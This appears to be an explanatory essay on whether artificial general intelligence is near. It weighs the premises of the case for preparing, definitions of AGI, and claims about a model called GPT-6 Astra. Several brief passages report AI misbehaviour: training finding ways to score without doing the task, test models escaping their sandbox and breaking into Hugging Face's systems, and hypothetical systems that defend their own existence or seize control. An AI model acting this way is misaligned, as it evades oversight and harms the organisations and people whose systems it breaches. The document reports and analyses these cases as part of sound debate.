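# Is artificial general intelligence close, and is uncertainty about it reason enough for alarm?

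## The argument and its separate steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program can beat every human player but do nothing else, whereas an AGI could learn accountancy, chemistry or how to run a small office about as well as a person would. In the 1990s few researchers would admit to working on AGI. Ben Goertzel, who did, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people considered anyone who talked of building real thinking machines "a nutcase". By the time Musser reported this in September 2026, the term had influenced trillions of dollars of investment.

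Leading figures in the field now disagree about whether AGI exists, is coming, or can exist. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed within days (The Tribune, *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*). A month later Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argued in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible.

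Other people say they cannot tell when anyone will build AGI, or whether today's methods lead to it at all, and argue that this uncertainty is itself a reason to prepare. Researchers' changing views are part of the background. In *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans observed in 2024 that serious AI scientists who had thought AGI was probably decades away were suggesting it might be much closer.

### The premises

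Written out, the case for preparing runs as follows.

1. AGI is possible in principle: no law of physics or mathematics rules it out, whatever the cost or the time needed.
2. Nobody can rule out that AGI is near, meaning that people could build it within about a decade by methods that exist or by modest additions to them.
3. The arrival of AGI could do very great harm.
4. A danger of that size deserves attention even at a modest probability.
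5. So AGI deserves attention now.

The listed steps don't include a claim that AGI will come soon or that it will do harm when it comes, which makes the argument attractive to people who distrust forecasts. But "nobody can rule it out" is true even of a one-in-a-billion chance, which is far smaller than the modest probability in premise 4. The conclusion follows only if premise 2 means that the chance of AGI being near is large enough to matter, which is stronger than its wording. A defender therefore needs to argue for the stronger claim.

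Numbers make the step visible. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1: someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow thinks rain one-ninth as likely as no rain. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.95 that AGI is possible in principle, 0.1 that it is near if it is possible, and 0.1 that it would do very great harm if it came that soon. (These figures are invented, to show the arithmetic.) The credence in the whole chain is the product:

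$$0.95 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0095$$

or a little under one in a hundred. Replace the middle figure with 0.001 and the product falls to about one in ten thousand. Both people "cannot rule out" that AGI is near, and they may reasonably want quite different things done about it.

Credences of this kind are hard to check against events. Suppose one person gives AGI a 2 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and another gives it 0.002 per cent. If the decade passes without AGI, the first person had assigned that outcome a probability of 0.98 and the second 0.99998. The outcome therefore favours the second person's credence by a factor of only about 1.02, although the two credences differed a thousandfold. Support for one figure over the other has to come from measurements of what AI systems can do, the record of past forecasts, or arguments about what the methods can achieve.

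### How each premise can fail alone

Landgrebe and Smith deny premise 1. They accept that the mind is physical, but they argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in its surroundings. If they are right, the argument fails, however bad AGI would be.

The computer scientist Peter Denning also holds that AGI is impossible in principle, so he rejects the argument's first premise, but he reaches something close to its conclusion on other grounds. He thinks nobody can encode tacit knowledge, the unspoken know-how in common sense, bodily skill and culture, for a machine without losing its meaning. Yet he expects networks of AI agents to develop an intelligence of their own, short of general human intelligence, that people will be unable to interpret and may be unable to align reliably with their intentions.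 Rambler's *Раскрыта черта ИИ, которая не даст ему сравняться с человеческим разумом*, an account of his book on Alan Turing's mistakes, brought his view to Russian readers.

Someone else may grant that AGI is possible but reject premise 2, at least in the strong reading the argument needs. They might start from a low probability for any particular decade, since AGI could arrive in any of a great many decades, and then deny that recent progress is progress towards AGI. The usual reply is that this decade is not a random one, because several of the world's richest companies are trying to build AGI and their efforts have produced rapid advances. This reply justifies a higher probability but doesn't establish how much higher.

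Premise 3 could be false even if AGI arrives next year. In a discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one reader distinguished two kinds of disempowerment. In one, people receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but live well and are mostly treated well; in the other, AI systems keep them poor and oppressed. The reader thought the first was more or less the default and had no great objection to it. Someone who shares this view can accept every claim about how close AGI is and still see no great danger.

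Premise 4 is a claim about how to act, so no fact about AI will settle it. A critic may say that society cannot respond to every catastrophe someone can describe, and that a danger must reach some higher probability before it deserves public money and concern. A related objection is that the argument assumes, without listing it as a premise, that attention now can do some good. If nobody can usefully study the safety of a machine whose design is unknown, there might be nothing people can do yet, even about a real and serious danger.

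Premise 3, the one about harm, has the largest literature of the four. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), a blog post written after a gathering of people in the field, lists at least six distinct arguments for making AI safety a priority. A reader can accept any one without the others, so refuting one still leaves the rest to support premise 3. Which of the six is best is a separate question from whether AGI is near and what uncertainty about it justifies. We can examine those two questions without fully arguing for premise 3, by assuming some credence in very great harm and asking what follows.

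### Possible, buildable and near

The claim that people could build AGI with enough time is stronger than the claim that AGI is possible in principle, but weaker than the claim that it is near. It means that people could find a working design and pay for it if they had a century, or several. Arguments about AGI often go from "possible" to "near" without addressing this middle claim, and nuclear fusion shows how far apart the two can be.

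Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. In August 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington explained to a meeting in Cardiff how the stars could draw their energy from fusing hydrogen into helium. CCFE (2020), Britain's fusion laboratory, counts his lecture as a founding moment for its field. Eddington said that if the stars do run on this energy, that brings "a little nearer to fulfilment our dream of controlling this latent power". Schutz (2020), in *Eddington in Cardiff 100 years ago today*, quotes the full sentence, in which Eddington adds that the power might also serve for the human race's suicide.

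Eddington was right about the stars, so the Sun proves that fusion is possible, but it has never shown when a fusion power station would run. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Bhabha had better evidence than Eddington, because hydrogen bombs had by then produced fusion on Earth.

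Seventy-one years later, the remaining work is quite specific. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, gives three conditions for useful fusion energy. Engineers must heat the fuel past its ignition point, which for deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is above 100 million degrees Celsius. They must keep the reaction going until it has released more energy than it took to start. Then they must turn that energy into a usable form, such as electricity. Only one machine has passed break-even, the second condition, as Shankland (2026) acknowledged in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, writing on behalf of a company that hopes to build the next. Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) counts 42 active fusion devices across the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain, and finds that nobody has yet demonstrated all the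 parts of a power plant working together. Companies still promise dates. Helion, an American start-up, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) sets that plan against doubts about the physics.

The Sun is a poor guide to when fusion power will arrive, because its own gravity holds the fuel together, while a reactor has to use magnets or lasers. Someone in 1920 who reasoned from the Sun that there would be a fusion power station by 1930 would have been badly wrong. So would someone who concluded in 1930, from the lack of a power station, that there would never be one, since the delay was evidence only that the task was difficult. People can make the same two mistakes when they reason about artificial general intelligence from the human brain, a natural example of general intelligence.

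Some people have used fusion to argue for a stronger conclusion. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, an older forum post, argues that fusion should come first. Fusion has well-understood physics, a blueprint that scientists agree will work, and an international consortium with tens of billions of dollars. By the post's account, AGI has no agreed theory, no design that most experts expect to work at any scale, and projects costing tens of millions.

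The comparison of budgets has since reversed. Private fusion companies had raised $14.2 billion by July 2026, according to the industry survey cited in World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power*, while Musser mentions trillions for AI. The point about theory still holds, but it proves less than it seems to because it assumes that people must understand a thing before they can build it, and the builders of present AI systems do not work that way.

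### How current methods work

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts as a neural network, which is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. At first, these numbers are random. In the first stage of training, a program shows the network a passage of text with the next word hidden, and the network gives every candidate word a probability. The program measures how far this guess was from the real word and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. As Musser explains, predicting the next word well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, since the passage may be about chemistry or a court case.

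The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a software bug, and an automatic check or a human judge scores the attempt. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make whatever led to high scores more likely. The model has no text to imitate at this stage, and it can find methods that nobody showed it. It can also find ways to score well without doing the task.

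Developers then run the model as an agent. Software around the model, known as a harness, gives it a goal and tools such as a web browser. The model writes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or abandoned. Astra works this way. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and testing software among its jobs, and Fried describes a demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract while booking a tennis court. Astra's training run used more than 100,000 specialised chips.

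Developers choose the data, the scoring and the size of the network, but they don't write down how to do chemistry or read a contract. They find out which abilities the network has learned by testing it, and much of the uncertainty in premise 2 comes from this. A fusion engineer can measure how far a machine falls short, because physics defines the quantity to measure and the value it has to pass. There is no such quantity for general intelligence, so neither AI developers nor their critics can calculate whether more training of the same kind will produce it.

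### Two errors and three kinds of alarm

Anyone who has to act on such a credence can raise a false alarm or ignore a real danger. Avoiding one error tends to make the other more likely. A coastal town that evacuates at every tremor will rarely lose anyone to a tsunami, but after a few years some residents will ignore the siren. How readily to warn depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm each error would do.

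The harm from a false alarm about AGI depends heavily on what the alarm consists of, and "raising alarms" covers at least three activities. One is warning citizens and governments that AGI may be near and may be dangerous. If the danger never comes, the people who gave the warning lose credibility, and the public may have been frightened for nothing. Another is paying people to study how to keep advanced systems under control and to measure what the newest ones can do. A false alarm then wastes money and skilled people's time, though some of the work would be useful for weaker systems anyway.

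The third activity is restricting development, by laws or agreements that slow, license or forbid the training or release of certain systems. A false alarm here can do a lot of harm, because it delays whatever good the technology would have done, and governments do not always repeal rules that are no longer needed. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, makes this objection to campaigns for AI regulation. He thinks societies tend to regulate new technologies too heavily, so one more voice asking for rules pushes policy further past the best level. Evans suspects the motives of some companies that call for urgent government action, because they would profit from barriers against competitors, though he thinks many of the people raising the alarm are sincere.

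Binding checks before release would change policy. In September 2026, the American government's pre-release review of new models was voluntary, and Europe had no pre-release check, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

Even if Barnett's objection is entirely right, it doesn't count against research and monitoring. A good case for a research budget also doesn't by itself justify a ban. A credence of one in a hundred might be more than enough to justify the budget but far too low to justify the ban, so two people who agree on premises 1 to 3, including the numbers, can still disagree about what "attention" in the conclusion should mean.

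## What counts as AGI, and whether it already exists

Two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because the term has several incompatible definitions. It also has two origins. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a little-noticed 1997 article on military technology. A few years later, a group of researchers needed a title for a book about machines with broad abilities, and one of them, Shane Legg, proposed the same words. The group heard of Gubrud's article only around 2005, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the dispute. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. By April 2026, Gubrud was saying that AGI had already arrived, according to a passing mention in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

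### Four definitions

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published the best-known formal definition in 2007. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards in return, and its intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does everywhere:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

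Here $E$ is roughly the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment. Each extra bit in the program halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. Nobody can compute $K$ for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. The formula also includes no threshold for AGI and doesn't refer to people.

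OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into two requirements, breadth and autonomy. The definition leaves out anything people do without pay. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, pointed out in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. An unchanged machine could therefore become AGI, or stop being AGI, because the labour market changed.

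Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), which Legg helped to write, replaces the single threshold with a scale. It rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from how well the system performs. A system that covers a wide range of tasks is "emerging" AGI if it does them about as well as an unskilled person, and "competent" if it reaches at least the median of skilled adults. The "expert" and "virtuoso" levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper put the ChatGPT of 2023 at the emerging level. It treats autonomy separately, as Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains in its summary. The scale lacks an agreed list of tasks, so two raters could place the same system at different levels.

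Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, separates breadth from performance even further. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning that the first large language models were already general, although they did most things badly. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees about today's models because they have to take in much of the internet before they can do anything. He expects a truly intelligent system to learn better than people do from far less reading.

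The most detailed definition is that of Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, who require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They borrow their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total, and a tester checks each with tasks adapted from human examinations. For long-term memory the tester might ask for the name of someone the system met the day before. Two models, both now old, received these scores:

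| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (out of 100)** | **27** | **57** |

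In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only these two models, so it has no figures for the systems people now argue about.

The totals depend heavily on how we combine the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 per cent overall with zero for memory storage, and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises simple averaging for a similar reason. If we use the geometric mean instead, multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, GPT-5's total falls from 57 to 0 because one of its scores is zero. The right average depends on the job rather than on psychology, because jobs differ in whether strength in one ability can make up for the lack of another.

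People also disagree about whether to count help from outside the model. The software around a model, called a harness, can save the model's notes and feed them back later, so that the system appears to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman treats it as a detail whether a system keeps its memories in the network's weights or on a scratchpad, as long as it learns and adapts. Brockman seems right that we should judge the whole system, since we don't consider an accountant less capable for keeping a notebook. But Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that notes will fail when a job needs days or weeks of accumulated context, which could be tested.

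The ten-ability definition excludes bodily skill and specialised professional knowledge, so a system could meet it without meeting OpenAI's, or the reverse. A system might pass all ten parts and still be unable to do most jobs, which usually take training beyond a general education. Another might outperform people at most paid work but fail the ten-ability test because it can't recognise rhythms. Defining AGI as matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks is closer to the ten-ability definition but more demanding, because it includes specialised tasks such as designing a bridge.

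### Whether people are general

All of these definitions except Legg and Hutter's measure AGI against human beings. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the name is a mistake for that reason. He wrote, "Human intelligence is nowhere near general", a remark that *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) uses as an epigraph.

LeCun supports this with a thought experiment about the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres from each eye. A surgeon cuts the nerve in infancy and inserts a device that shuffles the fibres into a random but fixed order. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the image. Some artificial networks don't rely on this and would learn equally well from either order. LeCun calls the argument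 a near-mathematical demonstration, which is too strong because nobody has performed the operation, but his point about specialised wiring is plausible.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, cites evidence from route-finding experiments. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two puzzles are almost the same in form, but only finding a short route resembles anything our ancestors had to do.

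Yampolskiy draws a stronger conclusion because he counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People don't meet that condition, so human-level AI would not be AGI, and a real AGI would be a superintelligence from the start. This follows from his definition, but few people who disagree about AGI use the term that way. LeCun himself allows that there may be such a thing as human-level AI. Anyone who objects to the word "general" can say "human-level" instead without weakening the case for preparing.

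The objection is a stronger argument against the idea of a human level. If human intelligence is a peculiar set of strengths and weaknesses produced by evolution, a machine built in another way will rarely have the same set. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Yampolskiy quotes, imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and hand-eye coordination on the peaks, and advancing computers as a flood slowly covering it. By the time the water reaches the last peak, the lowlands are far below the surface. So the first system to match people at nearly everything will be far better than them at many things, and there may never be a machine that is simply our equal.

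In Information Age, Johnson also asks which humans "human-level" refers to and what tools they may use. Most people cannot multiply 317 by 913 in their heads, so a human-level AI in the strictest sense could fail at it too. A single adult, the best specialist in each field, and humanity as a whole would be three very different standards.

Goertzel, the AGI pioneer, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". It probably is arbitrary as a measure of intelligence, but it still matters because people currently do the work and guard the institutions that a powerful AI system might take over or break. The outcome depends partly on whether a system can do what people do, and do it better than the people trying to stop it.

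### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Brockman's claims at Astra's launch were weaker than the headlines. Fried reports that he ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era" and suggested that Astra might be the model people would look back on, but left users to decide whether it met the definition. Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in OpenAI's launch materials. Before the launch, Brockman told Stratechery that AGI was "this almost blurry thing" and that he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Earlier in the year he had put himself at "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

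OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once contained terms that depended on AGI, which gave the word legal consequences. A fixed period has since replaced those terms. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI, he answered that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission or a spiritual idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

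Jensen Huang of Nvidia was blunter, writing on Sunday 6 September that AGI had arrived. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips; a deleted earlier version of the post gave the number as 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does have one, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make his claim false.

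But Huang gave nothing that could be checked. Some months before, he had also declared on a podcast that AGI had been achieved, using a modest definition of AGI as an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He added that the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia was zero. Such an agent would fall far short of OpenAI's charter definition.

The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, made a more systematic attempt in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The paper first notes that neither executive named a definition or a test. It then compares Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine should pass for a person in conversation. Some of these tests require a body, such as the one in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's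 kitchen. Another, proposed by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, measures whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do.

Astra has no result of its own for many of the tests. For Turing's test and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot account for, the table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. The society concluded that the published evidence did not yet establish that Astra was AGI. It also distinguished between what nobody had tested and what Astra could not do, a distinction missed by many people on both sides who reached quicker verdicts.

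It also matters which system gets credit for a result, because a company's systems may together be able to do nearly everything even if no single one can. Within days of the two executives' statements, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check.

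Others gave firm answers on both sides. The consultancy Forrester published criteria for AGI in 2025 and later declared them met in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. But the first of its four stages requires only that a system be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision", which seems too narrow to call general. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would eat his hat if researchers could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

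Huxiu argues that the disagreement is evidence that AGI doesn't exist yet, since nobody would dispute the real thing. This doesn't follow, because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what a word means. Biologists, for example, have long argued about whether viruses are alive, though they largely agree on what viruses do.

### A bet on ten tasks

People can avoid arguing over a definition of AGI later by agreeing on test tasks beforehand. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a public bet of this kind with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. If AI systems can perform eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage's side is a good bet for someone who puts the chance of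 success above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI was general in the sense AGI requires.

They expected four of the tasks to be within the reach of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film, including when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries with no made-up facts
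- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two more tasks require an expert's skill: writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four are at the limit of what the most gifted people can do. An AI system would have to write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can verify. A panel of judges decides. Ten entirely separate systems don't count, and adapting a system to a task should take no more than roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

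The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces a comment Marcus wrote when Astra appeared, saying that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the judges may disagree. Two of the tasks look closer to being met than his remark suggests. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is the kind of translation the proof task requires, although the bet's terms propose translating twenty papers from different areas of mathematics with no failures. Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, though its score depended heavily on the harness. Those games are small and closed, and the bet's requirement of "almost any new video game" is much wider.

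Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI, and the arithmetic supports this. Six of the ten are below the level of the most gifted people, so a system must also do at least two of the other four to reach the eight needed to win the bet. Hardly any person could do that. Success would therefore be strong evidence that a system matches people, as Marcus and Brundage say, but failure would show little, because a machine could match an educated adult at everything and still write mediocre screenplays.

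### The exchange in *Nature*

Several months before Astra, Chen and colleagues argued in an essay in *Nature* that human-level artificial intelligence already existed. They relied on accumulated evidence of what language models can do, including passing the Turing test. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a reply in the same journal. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing performance on tasks with intelligence.

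The reply contains two separate arguments. The first is that benchmarks are a poor sample of what a system will face. Developers train models on the tests or on very similar material, and the models then do worse when conditions change slightly. In medical studies cited in the reply, models kept answering correctly after researchers removed key information from the questions, so they must have been using something other than the medical facts. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that some judges took for a person, owed its success to conversational tricks and gullible questioners. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an older case, the horse Clever Hans, who appeared to do arithmetic but was reading the body language of the people around him.

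The other argument is that even good performance on a wide range of tasks would not be enough, because quite different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason about humanity. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a comparison in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but the people became less confident when evidence was thin or contradictory, while the models stayed confident.

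The philosopher Edward Feser makes a purer version of this second argument. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes him as saying that Turing's test, by its nature, cannot distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation.

The sampling argument is the better one, and it fits the history that Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to. They say that Chen and colleagues have abandoned the original meaning of AGI, citing Legg and Hutter for that meaning. But Legg and Hutter define intelligence entirely by performance, so an agent that achieves its goals in enough environments is intelligent, whatever goes on inside it. Their definition can support the objection that a few dozen benchmarks are too small a sample of environments, but not the claim that behaviour could never be enough. The news experiment also belongs with the sampling argument, because misplaced confidence is a kind of behaviour,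 and a test that scored confidence would have detected it.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI would add no more than 0.66 per cent to productivity over ten years, and a finding that few firms see meaningful returns. Both date from 2025 and concern earlier models, and firms can be slow to adopt even very good AI.

Astra is a hard case for both sides. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and helped improve a known result about the gaps between prime numbers. But it scored only 59.3 per cent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on one of multi-step workflows. AI has also struggled with practical work outside benchmarks. Huxiu describes an AI system managing a small San Francisco shop that fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four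 months.

The improved mathematical result is evidence that such systems do more than repeat what they have read, because nobody had written it down before. Chen and colleagues could add that a system can be bad at shopkeeping and still be intelligent, since plenty of fine mathematicians would make terrible shopkeepers. But this comparison doesn't show that the system is general, because most mathematicians could learn to pay the rent on time. People's abilities tend to go together, so we can usually trust someone who does something very hard with easier things, but the case of Astra shows that we can't safely assume the same of machines.

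Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model a genuine advance and suspects that it does best where answers can be verified. This is possible in mathematics but mostly not in running a shop. The evidence available in September 2026 did not show that Astra matched people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and the office scores suggest that it didn't. But by Agüera y Arcas's standard, it was AGI, and so were its predecessors several years earlier.

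### The definition that matters for danger

An argument about danger needs a definition of AGI based on what systems can do, because a machine that breaks into a bank does the same harm whether or not it has real understanding. Which abilities matter depends on the harm in question. For mass unemployment, OpenAI's definition is close to the right one, because employers will replace workers with whatever does paid work better and more cheaply. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their ten abilities are a poor guide to this risk.

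Neither definition fits other harms. Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous systems that could arrive before AGI, including one that could design a virus capable of causing a pandemic, one that could run a sophisticated cyberattack on a power grid or financial system, and one that could keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. Yampolskiy likewise argues that an AI need only be superior to people in "a few strategic domains" to be dangerous.

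OpenAI rates Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In July 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from their enclosed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fried reports both facts in the same article as Brockman's remarks about the AGI era, and neither depends on whether Brockman was right.

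Generality still matters for the largest fears. To take control from people and keep it, a system would need to plan over months, deal with human opponents and recover from surprises, and a failure of memory or judgement at any point could stop it. The shop that couldn't pay its rent is mildly reassuring about that kind of takeover, but not about the cyberattack, which may be over in an afternoon.

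The argument for preparing can also fail if "AGI" is used in two different senses. Someone might say that AGI is near, or already here, because language models can attempt almost any request, and then say that AGI would be catastrophic because a machine that outdid people at everything could overpower them. Each claim may be true in its own sense of the word, but together they give no reason for alarm because they describe different systems. Premises 2 and 3 have to be about the same abilities, which is easier to check when those abilities are named.

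## The human mind as proof that general intelligence can be built

Premise 1 in the case for preparing is that AGI is possible in principle. The usual support for it is the existence argument: human brains are physical systems and have general intelligence, so no law of physics or mathematics prevents a physical system from having it. This argument works even if LeCun is right that people are not fully general, because AGI only has to match people.

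Most people who use the argument want to show something stronger, that engineers will build such a system, perhaps within a lifetime. Some argue that engineers could copy the brain, and others point out that evolution produced brains without any plan.

### Copying the brain

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the argument from copying in three premises.

1. The human brain is a machine.
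2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long unless something stops people from building it, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is less than AGI, and by "before long" he means within centuries. In a critical reply, Prinz (2013) thinks the most serious problem is that human life may end long before the explosion of machine intelligence that Chalmers goes on to argue for.

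In this argument, a machine is any complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every organ other than the brain seems to fit that description. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers argues that a computer can simulate the physics of very small things to any degree of accuracy, so it can emulate anything made of them.

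Philosophers have attacked all three premises. Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm can reproduce, and Hubert Dreyfus denied that it works by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers answers that both treat the brain as a physical mechanism, so engineers could build a device that uses the same processes, whether or not we would call it a computer. John Searle and Ned Block object that a perfect emulation might still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, as an argument about danger must.

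That leaves the possibility of a non-physical mind that acts on the brain in ways no machine could copy. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this one, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

The premise about emulation contains two claims of very different strength. The first is that physics permits a simulation of the brain as close as anyone likes, which is enough to make emulation possible in principle. The second is that people will have the instruments, computers and money to do it within centuries. The first claim does little to support the second, because simulating every atom in a brain might need a computer larger than anyone could ever build.

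Chalmers remarks that the standard method of creating human-level intelligence is currently biological reproduction. Parents can do this without knowing how a brain works because they inherit a procedure that evolution took about four billion years to find. The other version of the existence argument starts from evolution's search.

### Birds, flight and blind evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared building artificial intelligence to heavier-than-air flight. He wrote that "birds, bats and insects clearly demonstrated the possibility" of flight before people achieved it.

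The comparison with birds supports the claim that general intelligence can be built. It also suggests that engineers need not copy nature's method, since aeroplanes have metal frames and jet engines where birds have feathers and muscles. But it doesn't help predict when general intelligence will be built. Leonardo da Vinci could watch birds in 1500 just as well as the Wright brothers could in 1900, but the Wrights managed to fly because they also had a light petrol engine and measurements from a wind tunnel.

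In Chalmers's evolutionary version of the argument, evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, we can probably do it before long. Engineers should be faster because, unlike evolution, they have foresight. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments here. One, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, has four premises.

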